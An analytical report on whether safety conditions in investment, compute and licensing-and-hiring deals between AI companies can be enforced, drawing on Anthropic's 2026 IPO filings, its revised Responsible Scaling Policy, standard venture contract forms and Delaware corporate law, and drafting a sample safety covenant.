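# Safety conditions in investment, cloud and licensing-and-hiring deals between AI companies

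## The three kinds of deal and what makes a safety promise enforceable

A safety condition, in a deal between AI companies, is a contract term that obliges one of them to address the dangers of its technology, for example by reporting serious incidents to the other or letting outside experts test a model before release. The companies that build the most capable models depend on a few others because they need more money than most investors can supply, as well as data centres full of specialised chips, which they mostly rent. Some start-ups run short of both and license their technology to a larger rival, which also hires their staff. A contract governs each of these relationships, so the investor, cloud provider or licensee could in principle ask for safer conduct as a condition of the deal. The difficulty is getting a promise that still holds when keeping it would hurt the company's business.

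### Money, computing power and people

In an investment deal, the funder pays cash and receives shares, or notes that convert into shares. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and agreed to add up to $20 billion if Anthropic met commercial milestones, according to a CNBC report cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Amazon can therefore withhold most of the money if Anthropic misses those milestones. Anthropic can limit investors' influence by giving them non-voting shares, and its strategic partners mostly own such shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

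In a compute contract, by contrast, the developer pays to use the supplier's machines for a period. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports from SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two clusters of data centres, and that either company can cancel. SpaceX can withhold the capacity, and Anthropic can stop paying its $15 billion a year. Anthropic has less freedom in its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that it owes them at least $276.2 billion in total whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it.

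A licensing-and-hiring deal differs from the other two kinds because the start-up has almost nothing left to withhold once its staff have moved, so it would have to secure any safety promise before they go. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft licensed the models of Inflection, a chatbot start-up, and hired most of its staff, including two of its three founders. Press reports put the price at about $650 million. Microsoft never bought the company, which carried on under new management.

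The same company often has two of these roles. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced a funding round that included $15 billion from the largest cloud companies, $5 billion of it from Amazon. The same announcement described an agreement with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity. That agreement, made in April, also committed Anthropic to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years, at least four times what Amazon agreed to invest under it. A strategic investor is one that is also a supplier, customer or competitor of the company it invests in. It has more ways than an ordinary shareholder to press for safety, but also more revenue to lose if doing so slows its customer down.

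### The parts of a contract that do the work

A representation is a statement of fact as of a given date. At signing, for example, a developer might state that no outsider has stolen its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the statement is false, the investor has a claim. A theft the following month would not make it false, so to cover later events the investor needs a covenant, which is a promise to do or not do something after signing, such as giving notice of any theft within three days.

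A funding condition is an event that must happen before the investor has to pay, such as delivery of an outside security audit. A developer that skips the audit breaks no promise, but it doesn't get the money. Losing the money would matter much more to a start-up with three months' payroll in the bank than to Anthropic. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and raised $81.3 billion in its share offering the next month, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

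The usual remedy for the injured side after a breach is damages. Damages suit safety promises badly, because the investor has to prove its own loss and a near miss may have cost it nothing. Lenders often charge a higher interest rate after a breach instead. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an example. Broadcom, a chip company, accepts notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but they carry 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract defines as a "Breach Period". Interest compounds quarterly, so on $1 billion of notes the difference is about $43 million in the first year, and Broadcom is owed it without having to prove a loss. A safety covenant could raise the interest rate after a breach in the same way.

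Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Normally, the parties who signed a contract have standing to enforce it, and an outsider does only if those parties intended to give the outsider enforceable rights.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form governs how directors weigh their decisions but does not promise any investor, supplier or customer a particular precaution, although it is sometimes confused with a safety promise.

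### A test in five parts

A safety term in a deal binds only if all of the following are true:

1. It states a duty: something that a named party must do or must not do.
2. It has a trigger that someone other than that party can verify.
3. It gives a remedy that costs the party in breach something it would rather keep.
4. The remedy belongs to someone able and willing to use it.
5. The parties cannot quietly waive or amend it.

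A clause in which a developer agrees to build AI "responsibly" is unenforceable because nobody could say what would count as a breach. A clearer clause would require the developer to tell its investor within 72 hours of any incident that it reports to a regulator, and would let the investor withhold the next instalment if it does not. The regulator's records would show whether there was an incident, and withholding the instalment would hurt the developer. The clause may still have no effect, because the investor might prefer to forgive the lapse and protect its stake.

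*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, gives grounds for that suspicion. It argues that suppliers and employees with a large stake in a start-up's future profits will push it toward profit even where the founders have deliberately weakened ordinary shareholders. Its main example is the OpenAI non-profit board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which funded OpenAI and had offered them jobs, and that Altman was back within days. The episode is imperfect evidence because the board's stated complaint was about Altman's candour, not safety, but it does show an investor-supplier siding with management against a board that put its mission first.

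A change to a safety promise is harder for outsiders to spot than a company's reluctance to enforce it. Two companies can always agree to change their contract, as Microsoft and OpenAI have done, and if one waives a term by email, outsiders may never hear of it.

### A policy that its author can rewrite

Most public safety promises by AI companies are in policies rather than contracts, and each company writes, interprets and amends its policy by itself. A policy can do good without passing the test above. Anthropic (2026) credits its Responsible Scaling Policy with forcing it to build better filters against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic also changed its mind about the policy, and was free to amend it.

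Under the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, a model that reached a given level of dangerous capability would require stricter safeguards before the company went further. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the original commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic could build models faster than it could meet the required safeguards. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in version 3.0, issued on 24 February 2026.

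Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. The capability thresholds had proved blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards for later thresholds also looked impossible for one company to achieve. The company cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which judged the strictest standard of protection for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if a careful developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*,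 an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic has replaced the pause with a roadmap of safety goals, which it expressly declines to call hard commitments, and a report every three to six months on the overall risk of its models. Two narrower promises to delay remain in an appendix, both for models that can dramatically speed up research. While Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If every competitor with such models can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its precautions match theirs.

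Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on, but thanked it for admitting this early rather than just before a release. Williams and Freund were milder in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research institute GovAI. They pointed out that the old policy already had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but Anthropic later widened it to any case where a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought an open retreat was better than a promise the company would not have kept. They also feared that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause less alarm than an actual pause if the company released the model anyway.

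Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answered the charge of bad faith in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but granted that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself to it. One critic replied beneath the post that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky and the critic hardly disagree about whether the policy was enforceable.

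Measured against the five conditions, the surviving promises to delay state a duty, but Anthropic itself judges whether the trigger has occurred, and the policy gives no outsider a remedy. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic must publish each new version and a record of the changes, so any amendment is public, but it needs no one else's consent. It amends the policy often, and its version list shows three further revisions by 26 May 2026. If the pause had been a covenant in an investment agreement, Anthropic would have needed the investor's consent to change it in February, and the investor could have asked for something in return.

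A contract can also require the developer to follow its own safety policy. If the duty is to follow the policy as it stood at signing, later rewrites don't change what the developer must do. But if the contract says "as amended from time to time", the developer can change its obligations by rewriting the policy.

Anthropic's reasons for the change still show the risks of such a covenant. A contract that froze the 2023 thresholds would have bound the company to tests it now finds inconclusive. It would also have given Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, which Williams and Freund list among the justifications for the change. Triggers based on events, such as a theft of weights or a reportable incident, are probably safer than triggers based on a judgement about what a model might be able to do.

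### What the public record can show

Private companies do not normally publish their contracts. Anthropic disclosed its financing terms because it decided to sell shares to the public, and in October 2026 it filed 33 exhibits with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits includes financing agreements with Amazon's cloud arm, Broadcom and Google, as well as a chip lease. It lists no cloud-services contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft, the three suppliers to which Anthropic owes the $276.2 billion.

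Anthropic also blacked out large parts of what it did file. The SEC's rules let a company omit information from a contract if the information is not material and the company treats it as private or confidential. The company first decides what to omit, and SEC staff may then examine the full text and ask it to justify the redactions on those two grounds, according to a guide by the law firm Skadden (2024). Anthropic's redactions include chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the units of capacity tied to Amazon's. Readers can see that a payment depends on a target but not what the target is, so they cannot tell whether an outsider could verify the trigger.

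The other side's filings are of limited help. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with everything its partners filed in 2026 and counted eighteen separate ties. Both sides named the relationship in four of them. Akamai, a cloud company, disclosed a commitment from Anthropic of about $11.6 billion that Anthropic's prospectus does not mention by name, while Alphabet, Google's parent, referred only to "a private company". Partners tended to name Anthropic when the supply contract was large relative to their own revenue, which is a sensible guide to what shareholders need to know but is unrelated to how much a contract matters for safety.

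The rest of the evidence comes from company announcements, press reports, court testimony and remarks by executives, which deserve less weight than a filed document. For example, the Broadcom interest rate comes from a contract that anyone can read, while the price of the Inflection deal comes from press reports.

The absence of a visible safety clause in a redacted contract is therefore only weak evidence that the contract has none. A company may redact only immaterial information, and it would struggle to describe a right to withhold billions of dollars after a safety failure as immaterial. If a filed financing agreement shows no such right, it probably does not contain one. But a duty to notify the investor after an incident costs little, and a lawyer could reasonably call it immaterial. It might be redacted, or be in an unfiled side letter or a cloud contract that no outsider has read.

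## What venture investors ask for, and how a safety covenant would work

Venture capital contracts are also private, but the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for American venture firms, publishes a free set of standard forms that lawyers adapt to each deal. Most financings start from these forms, and investors typically prefer them to a law firm's own versions, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *GC Primer Venture Financing Process Part IV Negotiating Terms and Transaction Documents*. The forms give a fair idea of what an investor asks for by default, though a developer with many eager investors can refuse much of it.

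### The standard documents

Under a stock purchase agreement, the investor usually buys preferred shares, which pay out before ordinary shares if somebody buys the company. The main points of negotiation are the price, the number of shares and the company's representations, according to the notes in the 2018 edition of NVCA's *Stock Purchase Agreement*.

The company's charter, which it files with the state, lists actions that need the preferred shareholders' consent. Lawyers call these vetoes protective provisions, and they typically cover issuing new shares and taking on large debts. Croke Fairchild's *Implications of decision in West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis* (2024) calls such blocking rights a key component of many investments.

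In a separate voting agreement, the shareholders promise to elect an agreed set of directors, some of whom the investors choose. Fan and Nguyen explain that investors use these board seats to help hire and fire senior managers and approve the budget. They cite a start-up called NetScaler, where one venture firm came to own 60% and a founder was left with 3%. An investor with 60% hardly needs a safety covenant because it can replace the management, but an investor with 2% has to rely on the company's promises. It may get extra promises in a side letter, an agreement between the company and a single investor that the other investors may never see.

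Most of the continuing promises are in the investors' rights agreement, so a safety covenant would fit best there. Under NVCA's *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (revised October 2025), a large investor may visit the company, examine its books and question its officers. But the company does not have to create new information or show anything it reasonably considers a trade secret or confidential. Those exceptions cover most of what an investor worried about safety would want to see. Test results for an unreleased model are confidential, and results from a test that nobody has run yet would be new information. Some investors can also send an observer to board meetings, but the company can exclude the observer whenever trade secrets might come up. Until the company goes public, investors also give up their right under Delaware law to inspect its records for a proper purpose.

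The closest thing in the form to a safety covenant is an optional anti-bribery clause. The company promises not to pay bribes, to stop and remedy any it discovers, and to maintain internal controls. It must also answer investors' questions about compliance and notify them promptly of any enforcement action. A drafter could adapt that structure to AI incidents with few changes.

An optional cybersecurity clause is weaker. It gives the company 180 days to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to assess its risks, restrict access and protect its data and systems. It covers trade secrets, which presumably include model weights, but does not require the company to tell investors about a break-in.

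### What investors ask about AI

AI first appeared in the American model forms as an intellectual property issue. Day Pitney's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Representations and Warranties Emerge in Venture Financing Transactions* (2024) describes three representations that NVCA had recently added to its stock purchase agreement. The company states that it uses generative AI tools in line with their licences and the law, and that it has not put personal data or trade secrets into any tool that learns from what users type. It also states that it has not used generative AI to develop its own technology in a way that it believes would materially weaken its ownership.

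All three statements treat the company as a user of AI, and they protect the investor from paying for technology that the company doesn't own or has leaked. A developer could truthfully make all three and then release a model that gives useful help with a chemical weapon.

The British forms now go further on AI. According to Northridge Law's *Early-stage investments*, they include "comprehensive company warranties in relation to AI and its uses", alongside updated warranties on intellectual property, business systems and data protection. A warranty works like a representation, so even a broad one would not oblige the company to test future models.

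NVCA's October 2025 revision was an opportunity to add something on severe harm. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) lists the revision's main themes as investment paid in stages, national security compliance and corporate governance. The revised rights agreement has a new annex of policies that a company should adopt within 60 to 180 days. The annex covers cash management, conduct, harassment, diversity, executive hiring, bribery and cybersecurity, but has no entry for AI. These are only examples, so an investor could add a policy on dangerous capabilities. But the company's board could later amend or drop that policy without asking the investor, just as Anthropic could rewrite its own.

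Day Pitney expected investors to ask for the AI representations more and more often, but gave no count of the deals that contained them. Better figures exist on a related question, whether venture firms check for harm to human rights before they invest. In 2021, Amnesty International reviewed what the 50 largest venture firms and three start-up accelerators had published, and wrote to them for more information. All but one of the largest firms lacked robust checks, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report finds world’s largest venture capital firms fail to demonstrate adequate human*.

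A second survey, by Amnesty International and the Resource Centre in December 2023, covered the ten funds that had invested the most in generative AI companies and the two accelerators with the most active investments in them. Hardly any were taking steps to safeguard human rights, according to Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023). Both surveys come from campaigners, and neither counted contract terms. A fund might do more in private than it tells Amnesty. Still, a fund that makes no check before investing is unlikely to have negotiated a detailed safety covenant.

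Some investors have made public pledges instead. In November 2023, Responsible Innovation Labs, an American non-profit, published voluntary commitments on responsible AI for start-ups and their investors, and dozens of venture firms signed up. The commitments include forecasting a product's risks and testing the product. Such a pledge may help a founder who already wants to run the tests, but it gives nobody a claim against a fund that signs it and then invests in a company that does no testing.

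### A covenant written out

Suppose that an investor pays $200 million for 2% of a developer worth $10 billion. The two could add the following section to the standard investors' rights agreement:

1. The Company shall give the Investor at least 15 business days' written notice before it releases a Covered Model. It shall not release the model until a Listed Evaluator has tested it for the capabilities in Schedule C and delivered a written report to the Board and the Investor.
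2. The Company shall notify the Investor in writing within 72 hours of learning of a Serious Incident.
3. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, an officer of the Company shall certify that it has complied with this section, or describe each breach.
4. The Investor may pass any notice or report under this section to a public authority responsible for AI safety.
5. Only the Investor may waive or amend this section on its side, and only in writing. The Company shall send a copy to every Listed Evaluator before the change takes effect.
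6. This section continues after the Company's shares begin trading on a stock exchange.

The definitions matter as much as the duties. "Covered Model" could mean any model that took more than a stated amount of computing power to train, and the company's cloud bills would help confirm that amount. "Release" should include selling access to a model and publishing its weights. A stricter draft would also cover the first use of a model by the company's own staff, since a model can do damage before any customer uses it. A "Serious Incident" could be a theft of weights, a death or serious injury, or any event that the company reports to a regulator. The listed evaluators should have no stake in the company, and neither side should be able to remove one without the other's consent.

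The draft requires a report, but the report doesn't have to be favourable. Requiring a favourable one would mean writing a pass mark into the contract, and Anthropic's trouble with its capability thresholds suggests that the parties would struggle to write one that lasted. It is easier to check whether a report exists. The weakness is that the company could release the model despite an alarming report, although its directors would then have to explain why they ignored it.

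The last three clauses fix problems in the standard NVCA form. One problem is the form's confidentiality term, which lets an investor use what the company tells it only to monitor its investment, and disclose it only to a short list of people, such as its lawyers, or where the law requires. Without the fourth clause, an investor that learned from the company that model weights had been stolen could not warn the authorities unless the law required it.

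The form also lets the company and holders of an agreed share of the preferred stock, often a majority, waive almost any term, even after a breach. Their waiver binds every other investor, including any that didn't know about it. The form makes an exception for provisions that name a specific investor, so the final contract should use the investor's actual name wherever the draft has "the Investor".

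The standard covenants also end just before a company first sells shares to the public. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so any covenant it had given on these terms would have lapsed then, when it had more money and customers than ever. Investors accept this for financial information because a listed company has to publish its accounts, but securities law provides no similar substitute for outside testing of a model.

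### What a Delaware company can promise

The NVCA forms are written for companies incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(a) of the corporation law puts the board in charge of the business. A promise not to release a model without an outsider's report takes part of the release decision away from the board. For a few months in 2024, lawyers had reason to doubt that a contract with a shareholder could limit the board in this way.

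The doubt came from a lawsuit over an agreement between Moelis & Company, an investment bank, and its founder, Ken Moelis. The agreement let him veto 18 categories of corporate action and control the size of the board, and gave him a say in its committees. A pension fund that owned shares sued, and in February 2024 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, struck down most of the terms. He accepted that companies often sign commercial contracts that restrict their boards, but he treated this agreement as a way of governing the company from within, which he thought belonged in the charter.

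According to Goodwin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024), most or all of the terms would have been valid in the company's charter. Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, notes that Laster also thought attaching them to preferred shares was arguably acceptable. So even under his ruling, an investor could probably have had a safety veto if the company put it in the charter, rather than in a side letter or rights agreement, where it risked being invalid.

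Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18), in force from 1 August 2024. Under Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company may now agree with a current or future shareholder to restrict its own actions, or to get the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies" before it acts. It may also promise that it or others will take or refrain from certain actions. The board must set a minimum that the company receives in return, which the investor's $200 million would satisfy. Those whose consent is required can include directors and shareholders but are not limited to them, so a contract could apparently require the consent of an outside evaluator.

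The official synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) explains the section's limits. Under such a contract, the investor has remedies against the company but not against its directors personally. The directors still owe their usual duties to the company and its shareholders, including when they decide whether to keep or break the contract. A court can refuse to enforce the contract, or limit damages, if making or performing it would breach those duties. A charter can also take away the company's power to make such contracts, which is a reason for an investor to read the charter before relying on one.

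A board could therefore decide in good faith that keeping the safety covenant would harm the company, then break the covenant and have the company pay for the breach. Directors of a public benefit corporation would probably find it easier to justify keeping the covenant, since they have to weigh the interests of people the model might hurt.

The Moelis case ended on 20 January 2026, when the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had sued too late. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026), the court found the terms at most voidable because the company could lawfully have adopted them another way, such as by changing its charter. Voidable terms stand unless someone challenges them in time, and the fund had waited nine years, against a normal limit of three. The court did not decide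 whether the terms had broken section 141(a), and it left room for later challenges to how a company uses such terms in a particular case.

The new section applies to contracts of any date, although Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, write that the amendments expressly did not apply retroactively. The act excludes only lawsuits that had ended or were under way by 1 August 2024, so an investor with an older agreement can normally rely on the section.

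Delaware law is therefore a small obstacle to a safety covenant signed today. The same synopsis confirms that an older part of the statute lets a company make similar promises to lenders and suppliers who own no shares. The harder problem is what the investor can do when the company breaks its promise.

### Four remedies for one breach

Suppose a rival is about to launch a better model, and the developer releases its own without notice or an evaluation. Criminals use it to shut down the computers of several hospitals, which lose $500 million. But customers like the model, and the developer's value rises to $40 billion.

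Contract damages normally compensate the party that sues for its own loss. The investor has no loss, because the 2% stake it bought for $200 million is now worth $800 million. The hospitals have lost a great deal, but they did not sign the contract.

In *Crispo v. Musk*, a dispute over Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, the Delaware Court of Chancery suggested that a company whose buyer backs out cannot recover the premium its shareholders would have received, because the loss belongs to the shareholders. *2024 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (Zeberkiewicz, 2024) explains that the legislature then let the parties to a merger agreement contract for a different result, including by setting penalties for a failed merger regardless of ordinary contract law on penalties. The change covers only merger agreements. If companies need a special statute to recover their own shareholders'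 losses, an investor has little hope of recovering losses suffered by an outsider, such as a hospital.

The parties could instead agree on a fixed sum, say $50 million for each release without a report. A court may treat the sum as a penalty and refuse to enforce it if it is out of proportion to any loss the investor could have expected. The investor would also in effect bear part of the payment through its shares, about $1 million if it owns 2% of the company and $10 million if it owns 20%.

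A court order to stop the release would fit the promise much better, because it prevents the harm without anyone having to put a price on it. The special difficulty with orders under section 122(18) arises when an action needs a shareholder vote that has not taken place, and releasing a model doesn't normally need one. The investor would still have to quickly persuade a judge to use a discretionary power.

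The covenant's main weakness is timing. If the company gives its 15 days' notice but has no report, the investor can go to court before the release. If it gives no notice, the investor may learn of the release from the news. A judge could still order the company to take down a model that runs on its own servers, but couldn't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

Under one option in the NVCA form, a single arbitrator decides all disputes except urgent claims about intellectual property. The parties should extend that exception to urgent safety claims, or the investor could spend the 15 days arguing over where to bring its claim. Arbitration may also be more confidential than a court case, so the public might never hear about the breach.

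**A veto** in the contract could forbid any release without the investor's consent. The company's lawyers would probably want that consent in writing before launch, which would catch careless breaches. But the veto is only a contractual promise, so a company could still deliberately ignore it. Zeberkiewicz notes that such a term may give the shareholder a claim for breach but not, by itself, the power to carry out or undo corporate action.

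A veto would be stronger in the charter, because the company could not change the charter by a private email to one investor. The charter is also public, so a later buyer of shares could read it.

The holder of the veto might misuse it, though. A cloud company that sells competing models could delay a rival by withholding consent, and the notes to the form already contain a caution about strategic investors that may compete. Making the evaluator's report the condition would be safer, because the investor would have no say once the report arrives.

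**A forced buy-back** would let the investor make the company buy back the investor's shares after a breach. Whether this is a serious threat depends on the price. Suppose the price is the original $200 million plus 8% a year, and the breach comes after two years. The company would owe about $233 million for shares worth $800 million. Using the right would cost the investor about $567 million, so it would not use it. The right would become valuable only if the company's value fell below about $11.7 billion, roughly 71% below its $40 billion peak, and by then the company might not have the cash to pay.

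A buy-back at market value would avoid that loss and would hurt the company, which would have to find $800 million. But Delaware law forbids a company to buy back shares when doing so would impair its capital, and section 122(18) does not override that rule. The buy-back would also remove the one shareholder that had insisted on the evaluation.

A court order backed by advance notice comes closest of the four to protecting the hospitals, and a charter veto tied to the report would make that order easier to get. Damages and a buy-back at cost both fail because they depend on the investor losing money, and in this example it made $600 million.

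### Whether an investor would insist

That gain is also the clearest reason to expect an investor to waive a breach. The investor shares in the revenue from an early release and bears little of the harm to outsiders. Enforcing the covenant would delay its own profit and start a quarrel with a management team whose next financing it may want to join. Under the standard form, the investor keeps its rights even if it delays using them. It could therefore overlook the breach for now and later trade its claim for something it values more, such as a larger allocation of shares.

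Competition among investors makes it harder to ask for the covenant. Fan and Nguyen describe a fear of missing out that has grown to "irrational proportions", with venture firms following the lead investors into anything to do with AI. A founder with several offers can choose one that has no safety terms. If every large fund asked for the same covenant, this problem would mostly disappear, and adding it to the NVCA forms would be an easy way to start.

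The opposing argument rests on reputation and liability. A fund that had waived the evaluation before the attack on the hospitals would not want that waiver read out in court. Its own investors, such as pension funds and universities, might also object. But there is little sign that embarrassment alone changes what venture firms do. Amnesty named the largest firms in 2021, and two years later it found hardly any action among the main investors in generative AI. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ.

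Liability has a better record of getting covenants into investment contracts. The NVCA form already contains several promises about matters of public concern, and many of them follow laws that could cost the investor money. One new covenant covers American restrictions on investing in certain foreign technology companies. The drafters explain in a note that these rules may prohibit many investors from putting more money into an affected company, so the investors have a "vested interest" in advance notice. If a company's failure to run a safety evaluation could make a fund liable, or bar it from the next round, lawyers would probably add a clause on evaluations to the form within a year or two.

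Liability could also discourage investors from asking for safety terms. A fund that receives incident reports and can veto releases will find it harder to claim later that it had no knowledge or control. Its lawyers may advise it to stay ignorant unless the law also penalises investors that fail to ask.

Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board, rather than leaving the matter to investors. Investors could not waive the requirement, but the committee's members would still be directors of a company under pressure to release its next model.

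Without such a law, the duty to report incidents is the part of the drafted covenant most likely to survive negotiation. Reporting is a small burden on the developer, and the investor wants the information because a theft of weights could destroy much of the value of its investment. The evaluation is harder to get because it can delay a launch, and both the developer and the investor make money from launches.

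## Money released in stages, and shares without votes

Anthropic's largest backers, Google, Amazon and Broadcom, negotiated their own agreements instead of using a trade body's forms. The registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026, with its exhibits and November amendments, shows how they attached conditions to tens of billions of dollars. These agreements support the argument that detailed safety covenants are practicable, but less than their length suggests, because most of the reported conditions measure things that both sides already wanted more of.

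### Revenue targets and units of capacity

Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, with $10 billion paid at once and $30 billion dependent on milestones, as Nolan reported in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026). According to Rijo, the exhibits let Google tie those milestones to Anthropic's revenue. An auditor can check revenue, and Anthropic would pursue it anyway. The condition therefore protects Google with little effort, since Google risks most of its money only if Anthropic's sales hold up.

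These milestone payments give Anthropic another reason to release models early. Suppose it is slightly short of a target and its safety staff want to test a new model for another month. Releasing the model now could bring in the missing revenue and, with it, billions of dollars from Google. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how likely this situation is, but a safety covenant would create the opposite incentive.

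Google also has some influence over whether Anthropic reaches the targets. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers' marketplaces, which bill customers and pass on the money, minus fees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Google could bring a target closer by promoting Claude to its cloud customers, or push it further away by favouring its own models. There is no sign that it has done either for this reason, but revenue is still unsuitable for a drafter who wants a trigger outside both parties' control.

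Amazon's conditions are about computing capacity. By June 2026 it had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, $8 billion of it in convertible notes and the rest in non-voting preferred shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). The latest $5 billion came from a financing facility capped at $20 billion, leaving $15 billion to draw. Press reports in April described the conditions on further funding as commercial milestones. According to Rijo's more specific account of the exhibits, the funding depends on units of capacity, though Anthropic redacted the number.

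Units of capacity are easy to count, but Amazon is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers of capacity. If Amazon delivers the units being counted, it can slow its funding of Anthropic by delivering late. The same problem would arise in a safety deal if an investor's money depended on a security audit that only the investor could carry out.

Investors led by funds that Apollo manages have committed $34.5 billion of debt to finance Anthropic's chips, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. The lenders expect to release it in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives, and to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. At each stage they can count the racks of chips, which they could seize as collateral after a default. Tying the money to deliveries therefore protects the lenders directly. A test for dangerous capabilities would mostly protect other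 people, so lenders have less reason to negotiate for one.

### Large stakes and no votes

The strategic investors' shares are mainly Class N. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares have the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public can buy, but no votes except where the law requires them. Delaware law, for instance, lets the holders of a class vote on a charter change that would specifically harm that class. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share, with one vote, when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

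After the share offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Neither company can vote in board elections. At most listed companies, shareholders that large could expect directors to listen to them about a safety problem, because they could vote against those directors at the next election. Even if Amazon and Google sold every share to buyers who could vote, the founders would still control 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a special share, and a separate trust elects most of the board.

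Shares without votes have mixed effects on safety. A cloud company that holds them can't vote out directors for delaying a profitable model, which is presumably part of the reason for withholding votes, but it also can't vote them out for releasing a dangerous one. Both effects are probably small, because a company that supplies Anthropic's computing power and sells its models has other ways to apply pressure. An investor without votes can still hold a safety covenant, because Delaware law lets a company make such a promise to any shareholder.

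The lack of votes reduces what the public can learn. The prospectus has sections on principal shareholders and dealings with related parties, but defines both groups by their voting shares. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic's largest relationships therefore fall outside the sections designed to show them. A reader has to piece together Amazon's position from the risk factors, the notes to the accounts, the exhibits and Amazon's own reports.

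Amazon's ownership is also capped at 12%, and Google's at 14.99%. Amazon's older notes, with a principal of $6.2 billion, convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares at about $3.37 each. At the offering price of $83, those shares were worth about $152.8 billion. Because of the cap, Amazon could receive only 293 million of those shares at the offering. The remaining notes became "rollover notes", which either convert at the end of each quarter as the cap allows or are repaid by Anthropic in cash when they mature. Without the cap, Amazon would have owned 23.6%.

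Amazon can own 14.6% of Anthropic under a 12% cap, probably because of how the cap defines the percentage. Amazon's preferred shares alone became about 1.64 billion ordinary shares, or 12.4% of the shares outstanding, yet the contract let some notes convert as well. The cap must therefore use a different share count. The figures fit if that count is roughly 16 billion, including many shares that Anthropic has not yet issued. Since even a numerical limit can depend this much on its definition, a safety trigger such as "serious incident" will need to be defined at least as carefully.

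According to the prospectus, Amazon "has elected not to waive" the cap. Amazon apparently has the right to waive it, so the cap probably serves Amazon's interests at least as much as Anthropic's. That makes it a poor model for a safety promise, which one investor shouldn't be able to waive when it becomes inconvenient.

### What Anthropic blacked out

Anthropic redacted mostly numbers, including several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. The structure of each payment is still readable, so any large safety condition should be visible.

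None of the reported conditions in the Google, Amazon or Broadcom agreements concerns safety. None of them makes a payment depend on an evaluation, a security audit or a limit on how customers use Claude, or lets an investor withhold money if Anthropic hides an incident. The redacted passages could still contain a minor duty to share information. The exhibits also include an investors' rights agreement, but if it follows the standard form, most of its promises ended when Anthropic's shares began trading.

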